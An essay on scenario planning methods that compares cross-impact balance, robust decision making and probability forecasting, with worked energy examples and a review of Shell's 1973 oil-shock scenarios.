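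θⱼ(l) = Σ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l), summed over all the other factors i.

The combination is consistent if, for every factor j, no state has a higher total than the one in the combination, that is, θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l) for every state l.

An invented example with three factors shows how this works. The cost of solar power falls slowly (S0) or fast (S1), climate policy is weak (P0) or strong (P1), and energy storage is scarce (G0) or cheap (G1). Each row below gives the push from one state:

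| Push from | Slow solar (S0) | Fast solar (S1) | Scarce storage (G0) | Cheap storage (G1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow solar (S0) | – | – | +2 | −2 |
| Fast solar (S1) | – | – | −2 | +2 |
| Weak policy (P0) | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Strong policy (P1) | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Scarce storage (G0) | +1 | −1 | – | – |
| Cheap storage (G1) | −1 | +1 | – | – |

Nothing acts on policy, so both of its states have a total of zero and either one passes. Take the future in which solar costs fall fast and storage is cheap although policy is weak (S1-P0-G1). Weak policy and cheap storage together give slow solar +2 − 1 = +1 and fast solar −2 + 1 = −1. Slow solar has the higher total, so the combination fails. The same sums for all eight combinations give:

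| Combination | Totals for slow and fast solar | Totals for scarce and cheap storage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0-P0-G0 | +3, −3 | +3, −3 | Consistent |
| S0-P0-G1 | +1, −1 | +3, −3 | Storage fails |
| S0-P1-G0 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | Solar fails |
| S0-P1-G1 | −3, +3 | +1, −1 | Both fail |
| S1-P0-G0 | +3, −3 | −1, +1 | Both fail |
| S1-P0-G1 | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | Solar fails |
| S1-P1-G0 | −1, +1 | −3, +3 | Storage fails |
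| S1-P1-G1 | −3, +3 | −3, +3 | Consistent |

Two of the eight possible futures pass. In one, solar costs fall slowly, policy is weak and storage is scarce. In the other, solar costs fall quickly, policy is strong and storage is plentiful. A morphological analysis of the same table would probably have kept all eight, because none of the pairs is impossible.

A similarly small share of combinations is consistent in larger tables. In Weimer-Jehle's own example, five people influence one another's opinions on a public question, and each may agree, disagree or be indifferent. Only two of the 243 combinations are consistent. In both, two people who don't directly influence each other hold the same opinion, because influence reaches them through the rest of the group. A discussion can easily miss such indirect effects.

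### A break that nobody wrote in

The matrix also shows what happens after something disturbs a stable future. If policy alone switches to strong in the future with slow solar, weak policy and scarce storage, solar's totals become −1 for slow and +1 for fast, so solar changes to fast. Storage's totals then become −3 for scarce and +3 for cheap, so storage changes to cheap. In two steps the system has reached the opposite future, and it stays there.

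No expert entered this break into the table. The direct push from strong policy to cheap storage is only +1, too weak to overcome the −2 from slow solar. Storage becomes cheap because strong policy speeds up solar, and fast solar makes cheap storage more likely. This resembles a hidden break, in which ordinary influences combine to produce an abrupt change, and it is the best argument for using formal methods to anticipate breaks. Vögele, Poganietz and Mayer, in *How to deal with non-linear pathways towards energy futures*, use a small cross-impact balance model for this purpose. They criticise the energy scenarios used in policy advice for extending trends in straight lines, although important variables moved very unevenly in the past.

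The example achieves inclusion but not timing, because its two steps have no dates. Cheap storage could follow fast solar after two years or fifteen. The matrix also doesn't explain why policy changed. An analyst can use it to find out which changes would spread, but has to come up with the initial change.

Suppose one expert thinks cheap storage helps solar much more than the other experts believe, and persuades them to raise that push from (−1, +1) to (−3, +3). Fast solar with weak policy and cheap storage then has solar totals of −1 for slow and +1 for fast, so it passes. The other seven combinations pass or fail as before. The set now has a third future, in which solar costs fall fast without policy support. Ties pass, so a one-point change on the seven-point scale, to (−2, +2), would have been enough to add this future.

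The extra point changes what happens in the model when policy support ends. Suppose that policy has been strong, solar costs have fallen fast and storage has become cheap, and a new government then withdraws its support. With the original scores, the system returns in two steps to slow solar and scarce storage. With the new score, it stays where it is, because cheap storage now keeps solar costs falling without help. A firm deciding whether to build a solar factory would want to know which outcome to expect, and the answer depends on whether an expert called one influence weak or moderate.

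The path a system takes can also depend on how the analyst updates it. Weimer-Jehle describes four update rules, including changing every inconsistent factor at once and changing only the most inconsistent one. All four find the same set of consistent futures, but they may reach them differently. Suppose that, with the new score in place, storage suddenly becomes cheap for some outside reason while solar is slow and policy weak. If the analyst changes the most inconsistent factor first, storage becomes scarce again and the system returns to where it started. If solar responds first, the system moves to the third future and stays there. If both change at once, they switch back and forth forever. Which outcome is realistic depends on how quickly each factor responds, and the scores don't measure that.

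### Germany in 2030

Weimer-Jehle, Wassermann and Kosow (2011) describe a real application of the method in *Konsistente Rahmendaten für Modellierungen und Szenariobildung im Umweltbundesamt*. They carried out a cross-impact balance for Germany's Federal Environment Agency, which needed consistent assumptions for its models of climate, energy and transport. The study ran from October 2010 to January 2011 and looked ahead to 2030. The agency's experts chose ten factors, including population, economic growth, the oil price, living space per head and the nitrogen surplus on farms. The researchers took most of the factors' possible states from published projections. The experts returned five sets of scores in writing, some of them partial, then spent a day discussing their largest disagreements.

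The ten factors gave 34,992 combinations, of which 22 were consistent and another 83 missed consistency by a single point on a single factor. None of these 105 futures combined a sharp rise in the oil price with only a slight fall in population, because the experts thought that expensive oil would weaken the economy, which would discourage people from having children or moving to Germany.

The most persuasive result came from a consistency check on a future that the agency had built by picking the most likely state for each factor separately. The combination failed on four of the ten factors, although each assumption seemed sensible alone. It paired expensive oil and weak, erratic growth with much larger homes and a very large increase in freight, but the experts' own scores implied that expensive oil and a weak economy would hold down both home size and freight. Planners who build a "most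 likely" future one trend at a time may be making the same mistake, which a consistency check exposes.

The exercise handled discontinuities less well. Strong economic growth, defined as 1.6 per cent a year, appeared in none of the 22 consistent futures. It did appear in some nearly consistent futures, and the researchers worked out what could justify it, such as an unusually large rise in labour productivity to make up for the shrinking population. But productivity was not among the ten factors, so a technology that transformed German productivity could have entered the analysis only as an unexplained contradiction. Even then, the table had no state for growth above 1.6 per cent.

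The agency's experts also chose two "wild cards" (unlikely events with large effects), a sharp fall in temperature and an economic crisis. Neither was a new technology. The group discussed them after filling in the matrix and had no time to add them to it. This was a limitation of the project rather than of the method, since Weimer-Jehle's 2023 book shows how to enter a global economic crisis into a matrix and recalculate the consistent futures, although someone still has to think of the wild card first.

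### Whether the results are more objective

In *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, Lloyd and Schweizer (2014) make a philosophical case for formal methods. Climate assessments use social and economic scenarios to estimate future emissions, and climate models calculate temperatures from those emissions. Researchers usually judge the scenarios' plausibility by methods that Lloyd and Schweizer consider highly subjective, so the projected temperatures depend partly on a step that outsiders can hardly check.

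Lloyd and Schweizer argue that scenario methods for climate assessments should be objective, because scientists use the assessments to learn how a real climate responds to emissions, and that response is the same whatever anyone believes. They distinguish seven meanings of "objective", consider the criticism that some of them do not suit scenario work, and conclude that the methods should satisfy all seven. They think cross-impact balance comes closer to this than the intuitive method.

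*Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) reviews what researchers had written about the strengths and problems of cross-impact balance, and the claims about objectivity it collects are more practical. A reader can look up any score, change it and rerun the calculation, and can also follow the reasoning if the team recorded it. Experts judge one influence at a time and a computer then checks the combinations, which makes it harder for the experts to steer the result towards a future they hope for. The review also quotes Lloyd and Schweizer's complaint that intuitive teams are "under-sampling the vast space of possible futures", whereas a computer can find unexpected combinations.

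The step from a real climate to objective scenarios is less convincing. The climate system exists now, so researchers can test their models against measurements, but how people will live in 2080 depends largely on choices nobody has made yet. Kosow describes consistency as a substitute for testing scenarios against evidence, which is impossible. A formal method therefore makes the procedure more objective, because others can follow the steps and dispute them. This matters a great deal when governments rely on the result, but it does not make the futures more accurate. The German team also warned that a second project using the same method on the same question, but with different people, would usually arrive at different scenarios.

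### The closed list

The most serious objection to formal methods is that people choose the factors before the search begins. A computer can search all 59,049 combinations of ten factors, but a larger computer will not help if a break comes from a factor they left out. Teams also have more to score as the list grows, from 90 possible influences among ten factors to 380 among twenty, so they leave out factors that seem secondary. A technology that is still minor when the experts meet is very likely to be one of them.

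Defenders of formal methods can reply that every method starts from a list. A two-axis team cuts its list drastically, whereas a formal team keeps ten or more factors in every scenario. A formal list is also public, so an outsider can notice that labour productivity is missing from it, which is much harder to do with a conversation the outsider did not attend. The search also finds futures that experts overlooked, as it did when researchers applied it to the climate panel's emissions scenarios, although those futures only recombined factors already on the list.

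A closed list of factors can also leave the causes open. "Cheap storage" in the solar example covers a new battery chemistry, a subsidy, or an invention nobody has yet imagined. The experts only need to judge what cheap storage would do, not how it would come about. If they choose factors that describe what their organisation depends on, such as its market share or the cost of a rival product, a break from an unknown source can still show up in the table. Wright and Goodwin's backward logic gives intuitive teams a similar advantage. The drawback is vagueness. "Battery cost collapses" covers falls of both 60 and 95 per cent, which might call for different decisions, so a set of scenarios can include the break and still get its size wrong.

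Near misses also offer some protection against omitted factors. The German researchers recommended looking at them partly because the factors left out might have made them consistent. In the solar example with its original scores, fast solar with weak policy and cheap storage fails by only two points, and an unlisted influence of (−1, +1) on solar would have let it pass. Four of the other combinations fail by six. An analyst can therefore treat a near miss as a future that one unlisted influence could make consistent. This works for small omissions, but a major break might have an influence of any size, and an analyst who allows for that can no longer exclude any combination.

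### Scores from the same experts

The people who fill in the matrix are usually the same kind of people who would attend an intuitive workshop, and they have the same blind spots. Eric Kemp-Benedict, who supports the use of cross-impact balance, warned that their worldviews influence the results and that this is "masked by the formalism". Other scenario methods have the same problem, but a table of numbers makes it easier to forget. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues add that a group's agreed score may reflect a majority vote or the influence of powerful members rather than shared knowledge.

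The usual remedy is to give each worldview its own matrix. If one group of experts thinks that cheap storage drives solar and another thinks that policy does, the analyst calculates both sets of futures and compares them. The two groups can then see exactly which scores separate their futures and argue about those. An intuitive workshop rarely locates a disagreement so precisely. But separate matrices add to the time and expense, which users name as a major drawback of the method, and they do nothing about a belief that all the experts share.

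Adding up the scores also assumes that a push of +2 from policy exactly cancels two pushes of −1 from elsewhere, though an expert choosing between "weak" and "moderate" may not have meant anything so exact. Each score describes the influence of one factor on another, which makes it hard to represent an influence that depends on a third. For example, cheap batteries might do little for electric vans until there are enough charging points, and then a great deal. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues say that users need considerable experience to handle such cases properly.

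### Futures that do not hold together

Some critics object to requiring consistency at all. Kosow reports the argument, from research on how societies change, that inconsistencies are a sign of change under way. The solar example supports this. After policy becomes strong, the system passes through slow solar with scarce storage, which fails the consistency test by two points, and then fast solar with scarce storage, which fails by six. It then reaches the new stable future. A list of consistent futures omits both intermediate states, although a power company might have to operate in them for years.

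*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) extends cross-impact balance by dividing the future into periods, working out how each period follows from the one before, and measuring how far the system is from a consistent state at every step. Some runs add a single strong shock in one period to show how well the system absorbs it. Others use different matrices for different "worlds", which allows for breaks that change the influences between factors. A third kind of run draws uncertain scores at random, so that futures that are rare under one matrix can turn up under another.

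Drawing scores at random is a sensible way to avoid settling on a single score in advance. If the push from cheap storage to solar in the example were equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, the future with fast solar and weak policy would be consistent in two thirds of the draws. But two thirds is not the probability of that future. Ross says that such shares are only frequencies among the runs, and describes the whole approach as "structured expert judgement" stepped through time. This will not satisfy risk assessors. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* says they usually want an estimate that may exceed the actual risk but never falls below it, and finds cross-impact methods without probabilities problematic for that purpose.

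Filling in matrices may soon take much less work. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) replaces the workshop with panels of experts simulated by artificial intelligence, then runs a large number of pathways from 2025 to 2050. With panels available on demand, an analyst could score twenty factors instead of ten and compare many sets of scores. It is harder to see how simulated experts would think of a cause that the literature does not mention, since they draw largely on what people have already written.

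## The case that neither method anticipates breaks

Defenders of both methods assume that scenarios should help an organisation anticipate a break, but many people who write or study scenarios disagree. Some practitioners use scenarios to help managers learn, and think it is a mistake to judge scenarios by how well they anticipate the future. Psychologists who score forecasts object that nobody can test a scenario that has no probability attached, and that a good story makes its readers worse at judging what is likely. Theorists of "deep uncertainty" also distrust forecasts, and prefer to look for a plan that would work in many futures, however likely each is.

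### Learning instead of foresight

Arie de Geus, a head of planning at Shell, described the purpose of scenarios there as "changing minds, not making plans". On this view, a scenario exercise is practice, like a pilot's simulated engine failure, and it succeeds if managers come out of it asking better questions, even if nothing in the scenarios ever happens.

But an airline can check whether the simulator works by comparing how trained and untrained pilots handle a failure. Scenario practitioners make claims that someone could check in the same way. Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire, in *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, list the benefits claimed in the literature, including that scenarios help organisations cope with sudden shifts. This claim about preparedness could be false even if we don't judge scenarios by whether they included the future that occurred.

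The evidence that scenario work helps people handle surprises is thin. Robert Lempert of RAND and three colleagues reviewed 52 studies for the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) and found "little compelling evidence" for the larger claims about scenarios. They did find signs of individual learning. Participants in one project rated their own skill at strategic conversation more highly afterwards. During a series of workshops in California, a water agency's managers and stakeholders came to understand the challenges of climate change better and changed their views on how to respond. Neither result shows that anyone handled a surprise better, and a good seminar without scenarios might have taught people as much.

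Learning from scenarios can also go wrong. Rowe and colleagues cite the management scholar Henry Mintzberg's objection that scenarios encourage managers to wait for the events they have already imagined. Managers may then be slower to notice an event that the scenarios left out.

### What scenarios did to experts' judgement

Experiments offer a more direct test of whether scenarios change minds. Early experiments on students had conflicting results. Paul Schoemaker found in 1993 that business students became less confident after working with scenarios, giving wider ranges for figures such as market share. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology undergraduates who had read scenarios were more confident in their fifty-year forecasts than a control group.

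Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran workshops with experts at three American transport agencies. Freight executives, government planners and others advised on investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. The researchers had written four scenarios using the two-axis procedure. Each expert first stated whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. They then spent the morning on a single scenario, and in the afternoon heard how groups with other scenarios had judged the same investments. They answered the same questions again after each stage.

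At a state transport department, 55 per cent of 343 judgements changed between the first questionnaire and the last, but the spread of confidence stayed about the same. At a port, 69 per cent of 285 judgements changed, while average confidence went from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. So the scenarios left overconfidence about the same. After the morning session, only about 36 per cent of the judgements that experts had been surest of had changed, compared with roughly seven in ten of the rest. This matters for anticipating breaks because scenarios are supposed to reach people who are certain that the familiar future will continue.

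The third workshop, at a federal agency, gives the best support for the learning defence. Twenty-seven experts chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. The options ranged from a fixed list of projects to a sum of money that planners could allocate later. The share of answers choosing the fixed list fell from 65 to 50 per cent, and the share choosing the second most flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent. Flexibility offers some protection against a break that nobody has anticipated. There was no control group because the agencies needed the advice, so we don't know how many answers would have changed after a day of ordinary discussion. The 351 answers are also weaker evidence than they would be if each had come from a different person.

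Anyone who relies on stories should also worry that a story can change experts' advice without giving them evidence about the future. Phadnis and colleagues assigned experts to scenarios at random within each type of employer, so the scenario an expert received was no evidence about which future was coming. Yet when experts at the port changed their minds about an investment that had proved useful in their scenario, 63 per cent of the changes were in its favour, against 47 per cent of changes overall. For investments that had proved wasteful, 69 per cent of the changes were unfavourable, against 53 per cent overall. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that a scenario helps experts think of new reasons for or against an investment. That may be so, but an expert who had been assigned a different scenario would have thought of different reasons.

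### Why a good story seems too likely

Suppose one of the van maker's scenarios has ten steps, from a new battery chemistry through a change in city rules to a rival's launch, and each step is 80 per cent likely given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11 per cent. A reader meets a likely step ten times in a row and comes away thinking that the story is likely. Even at 90 per cent a step, the probability would be only 35 per cent.

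Each added detail can only lower the probability of a story, yet it often makes the story easier to believe because it explains how one thing leads to another. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional analysts at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations that year. The second event cannot be more probable than the first, since it is one way for the first to happen. But the typical estimate was 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone.

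Formal scenarios are no better protected. If a scenario combines ten independent factors and each chosen state has a 60 per cent chance, the combination has a probability of about 0.6 per cent. The probability is higher when the states support one another, which a consistency check tests for, but it can never exceed that of the least likely state. A consistent future may therefore be much more probable than an inconsistent one and still be very improbable.

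This arithmetic matters more for some uses of scenarios than for others. If thirty mutually exclusive stories each had a 2 per cent chance and all ended with electric vans taking most of the market, together they would give that ending a 60 per cent chance. A board that prepares for the ending can read just one of the stories and miss little, but a board that plans around the order and dates of events is relying on a story with a 2 per cent chance of coming true.

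Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting probability estimates from political experts, reported a related problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In one exercise, people judged the likelihood of possible futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and worked through more specific scenarios of how each might come about. Thinking about a scenario made it seem more likely, but people did not lower their estimates for the others to match, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100 percent. The effect was greatest among those Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas rather than one big theory and were otherwise the better forecasters.

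The van maker's planners could easily do the same. Suppose they think there is a 20 per cent chance that the firm will lose most of its market and an 80 per cent chance that it won't. Someone then asks how likely the firm is to lose most of its market mainly through cheap batteries, mainly through diesel bans, mainly through a foreign rival, or mainly through a shift to rail. They answer 12, 10, 8 and 5 per cent. These add up to a 35 per cent chance of the loss, which brings the total for all the futures to 115 per cent.

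How much harm this does depends on the planners' initial estimates. If they had badly underestimated the risk of a break, as people do with causes that nobody has pointed out to them, raising their estimate might bring it closer to the truth. But the exercise makes whatever it describes seem more likely, including a break that was never going to happen.

### Scoring rare events

Tetlock's remedy is to ask for probabilities and check them. In the main study behind his 2005 book, experts answered questions with options covering every outcome, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. The standard to beat was random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that the questions looked between one and 25 years ahead, but that the book could report accuracy mostly for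 up to five years, by which time it had declined towards chance. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for the longer-range questions. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to borders.

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of the squared gaps between each probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The score works well when there are many events, but breaks are few. Suppose three planners each judge twenty possible breaks over a decade, and two of them happen. A planner who gave every break a 10 per cent chance scores

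(2 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1²) / 20 = 0.09.

A forecaster who gave every break a 20 per cent chance, double the true risk, scores 0.10. So does one who declared all twenty impossible, although that forecaster's firm would have prepared for none of them. Both score only slightly worse than a forecaster who got the risk right. A single organisation will never see enough breaks to tell these forecasters apart by their scores. Tetlock's approach is a good defence against inflated stories, but it cannot yet show which forecasters are good at predicting breaks.

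### How long-range technology forecasts have fared

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues checked some 300 old technology forecasts. They counted a forecast as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast period, which is three years for a ten-year forecast. About 38 per cent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did.

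Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a much more favourable result. They took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists whether each had come true. The average score, with partial credit, was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65.

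Most of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent probably comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as correct if a working system existed anywhere in the developed world by 2020, even one in experimental use. A device forecast in 1996 for 2020 that arrived in 1999 would pass. It would fail under the rule that Fye and colleagues used, which would not count an arrival before about 2013. The easier rule comes close to testing only inclusion, while the stricter one also tests timing. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, and their list includes near opposites, such as a forecast that a combat aircraft will carry a high-power laser and another that laser weapons will not be available on ground or air platforms. Such a pair tends to score about half whatever happens.

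Fye and colleagues found a similar division between methods. Quantitative forecasts were the most accurate overall, but expert forecasts had the highest number of predicted events that happened. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods at predicting when. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 423 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from farming to space travel, and found that analysing trends beat asking experts. Unlike Fye's study, which Mullins also worked on, it found no loss of accuracy as the forecast period lengthened.

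The better forecasts extended trends, whereas the numbers in a cross-impact matrix are experts' opinions. This makes the matrix more like the forecasts that did worse, so the result does not favor formal scenario methods. But forecasters who extend trends will miss nearly all discontinuities other than hidden breaks, which come from ordinary trends combining. They will still have good average scores, because discontinuities are rare.

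Some of the forecasts in Mullins's sample came from the founders of scenario planning. One source was *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had them judged by a panel, which considered fewer than half good and timely. About 80 per cent of those in computers and communication were right, and Albright's explanation was that these technologies were already becoming steadily more capable and less expensive in 1967. But steady trends do not guarantee accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasts of AI models' benchmark scores in 2025 were too low on a hacking test and too high on a programming test.

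Another source was the 1964 forecasting study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, who devised cross-impact analysis two years later. The study predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, asks whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. The decade in which the forecast came true depends on the answer.

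Muehlhauser concluded that it is difficult to learn much from such exercises, because the forecasters rarely stated how confident they were and there was usually no simple rival method to show whether their questions were easy. Kott and Perconti acknowledge a limitation that matters more for breaks. They checked only whether the forecast technologies appeared, so their forecasters could have missed many important weapons that did appear and still scored 0.76.

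These results apply only partly to scenarios, because scenario writers do not claim that each of their futures will happen. If four scenarios exclude one another, at most one can come true, so a success rate of 25 per cent would be perfect. But dating an event should be at least as hard in a scenario, and vague wording should be at least as much of a problem. The better record in information technology might also apply to scenarios, though Kott and Perconti admit that the reasons for it are far from obvious.

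### Decisions that nobody can repeat

Shackle, the economist who proposed rating outcomes by how hard they are to believe, would have rejected scoring in such cases. Derbyshire (2017) sets out the reasoning in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*. A probability is useful when someone can repeat a trial, such as a coin toss, and count the results. Shackle called a decision "crucial" if making it changes the circumstances so much that nobody can ever face it again. When a government builds one weapons system instead of another, its enemies respond, and it cannot return to the situation in which it chose. A break without precedent therefore has no base rate, because there are no similar cases to count.

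In Shackle's alternative, the decision-maker judges each option by one possible gain and one possible loss instead of a list of probabilities. They imagine the gains and losses that might follow from the option and ask how surprising each would be. They then pick the gain and the loss that most command attention because they are both large and easy enough to believe, and compare the options' pairs according to how much risk they can stand. If the van maker built only diesel vans, the gain might be steady profits and the loss might be the whole business. Derbyshire argues that scenario writers do this when they look for extreme but plausible outcomes. During the 1970s, Shell's planners refused to attach probabilities to their scenarios because doing so led people to stop examining futures that seemed improbable but could do great damage.

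Shackle's ratings of surprise also avoid the problem that Tetlock found, because they do not have to add up to one. But that requirement is what exposed the problem, and without it nothing in the method will show that a team's ratings are badly wrong.

Forecasters can also answer the argument about base rates. A planner can give a probability to "something that is not on the list". Shackle thought that this merely admits that the list is incomplete, but the admission is useful if someone can estimate the probability, and a rough estimate exists for breaks as a class. AI Impacts found about one large, robust jump per technological trend per thousand years. The atomic bomb had no precedent, but other unprecedented jumps had happened before it. A firm can use this base rate to decide how much to spend on flexibility, but not which changes to prepare for.

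### Plans that survive many futures

*Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research* (Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte, 2017) describes uncertainty as deep when analysts do not know, or decision-makers cannot agree on, how the main forces interact, how probable their values are, or how much each outcome is worth. For such cases Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making, which tests a plan against many possible futures instead of predicting one. The analyst simulates the plan on a computer under a great many combinations of assumptions and looks for the combinations in which it fails. A statistical algorithm then describes the failures as simply as it can, for instance as "battery costs halve within eight years and at least ten large cities restrict diesel". The analyst changes the plan to deal with them and runs the simulations again.

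Scenarios usually go into an analysis, but in this approach they come out of it. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) defines them as sets of futures in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals. Unlike a story, such a scenario bears directly on a decision. This approach excludes an improbable future in which every plan does equally well, however dramatic that future is.

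The van maker's choice might look like this, with invented profits in millions:

| Plan | Diesel holds | Gradual shift | Battery costs collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel vans only | 100 | 50 | −60 |
| Electric vans only | −40 | 40 | 120 |
| Chassis that takes either | 70 | 60 | 60 |

Whichever future arrives, the shared chassis is at most 60 million worse than the best plan for it. Diesel alone can be as much as 180 million worse, and electric alone as much as 140 million. A board could therefore agree on the chassis without agreeing on probabilities.

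A forecaster would point out that the shared chassis earns 30 million less than diesel vans if diesel holds. If we leave out the gradual shift and let p be the probability of a collapse in battery costs, diesel vans earn 100 − 160p million on average and the chassis 70 − 10p million, so the chassis is better only if p is above 20 per cent. At a rate of one jump per thousand years, p would be about 2 per cent over twenty years, and the board would give up 27 million on average for protection it probably won't need. It could still reasonably choose the chassis if a loss of 60 million would close the firm, or if falling battery prices suggested that p was much higher. Robust planning only requires the board to judge whether p is above or below 20 per cent, which is easier than estimating it exactly. But this is still a judgement about how likely the break is, which Lempert's method was supposed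 to avoid.

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, given several goals and a very uncertain future. All participants explored a large set of options with a computer tool, which presented the uncertainty to some as a forecast with best-estimate probabilities and to others as a set of scenarios. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but those who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose strategies that did well across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

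This is good evidence that scenarios steer people towards robust plans, and it agrees with the transport experts' shift to flexible options. But if the worst cases are very unlikely, people who plan for them will give up a lot for little benefit, as the van maker might. The experiment also did not test the hardest part, coming up with the futures, because participants chose among ones that the researchers had already built into the tool.

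Robust planning in practice has the same limit as the closed lists of formal scenario methods. Suppose parcel companies stop buying vans and instead hire driverless ones by the hour from a software firm. All three of the van maker's plans might then lose money, and simulating even ten thousand futures would not reveal this, because the model assumes that customers buy vans.

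## What Shell's scenarios foresaw and missed

The intuitive method owes most of its reputation to one success, Shell's anticipation of the oil shock of 1973. Enough of Shell's scenario books survive to compare them with events. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) is an insider's account that quotes the books by page. Michael Jefferson became Shell's chief economist in January 1974 and worked on the scenario team until 1979. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022) draws on Wack's papers and the British National Archives. Several of the best predictions in Jefferson's account are Jefferson's own, so the passages quoted from the books are better evidence than the hunches Jefferson remembers having.

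### The oil shock of 1973

In January 1971 Shell's planners studied how much exporting governments would take for each barrel of crude. According to Jefferson, they apparently could not conceive of a price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or above $3.50 by 1985. Shell's expectations then changed quickly:

| When | What Shell's people expected | Expected date | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1971 | Slowly rising prices | – | $2.75 by 1975 |
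| October 1971 | "A major world energy crisis" | In 10 to 25 years | – |
| September 1972 | A "major discontinuity" in the oil market | Around 1975 | – |
| January 1973 | A break in price and supply, in three scenarios | Before 1980 | $6.15 |
| What happened | An embargo and a fourfold price rise | October 1973 | $11.65 in January 1974 |

The price in the last row is the posted price of Arabian light crude, on which exporting governments based their taxes. Buyers paid somewhat less.

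Shell passes the test of inclusion because, nine months before the embargo, its managers had a crisis scenario in which oil prices shot up and exporting governments took control of the industry. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, count six scenarios in that January 1973 round, so half the set contained a break.

The scenarios were less accurate about timing. Wack expected the break around a planned 1975 meeting of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, but it came only thirteen months after the warning. That was less than half the expected wait, which puts the forecast outside the 30 per cent margin that Fye and colleagues allowed. An early break was also more harmful than a late one, because it left Shell less time to respond, and a company can cancel a refinery in thirteen months but can't build one.

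Shell's planners were most wrong about the size of the change. The highest oil price in their scenarios, $6.15, was little more than half the actual price. A manager who had prepared for $6.15 would have expected customers to cut back, but less sharply than they did. Jefferson adds that the effects on growth and inflation were worse than Shell's national companies had expected, and that the growth estimates circulating inside Shell in January 1974 were still too optimistic.

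The planners' reasoning about causes held up fairly well. They had argued that exporters would limit output in their own interest. The immediate trigger was instead a war, after which Arab producers cut supplies because of Western support for Israel. But the price stayed high after the embargo ended in 1974, as the planners' argument implied.

Crediting the scenario method with this success is much harder. BP also warned the British government, and OPEC had already begun to win higher prices in negotiations in 1971, so anyone in the industry could see that the exporters were growing stronger. Wilkinson, who had worked on Shell's scenario team, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the operation. They found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies, and included the 1970s oil crises in that judgement.

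### Warning governments

Shell's executives also used the crisis scenario to persuade governments. In autumn 1971 David Barran, who chaired Shell's British parent company, went to warn the prime minister, Edward Heath. Victor Rothschild, who had recently retired as Shell's research director and now ran the government's think tank, the Central Policy Review Staff, considered Shell's report "dynamite". The Treasury and the trade department expected oil prices to fall.

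In May 1973 Rothschild's think tank completed an energy report with its own three scenarios. Oil rose from $2.20 a barrel to $3.75 in the mildest, $6 in the middle one and $9 in the worst. Rothschild told ministers that prices might quadruple, and within eight months they had. The think tank's worst case was much closer to the outcome than Shell's.

Turnbull notes that the think tank's figures resembled those Barran had given in October 1971. Jefferson, who travelled with Barran before joining Shell, recalls suggesting a price of $10 to $12 to him. If both accounts are right, the best estimate came from a conversation between two people who knew the industry, and Shell's planners then published a lower one. Jefferson's figure rests on memory, but the gap between Barran's warning and the January 1973 book suggests that the team's procedure missed some of what people at Shell suspected.

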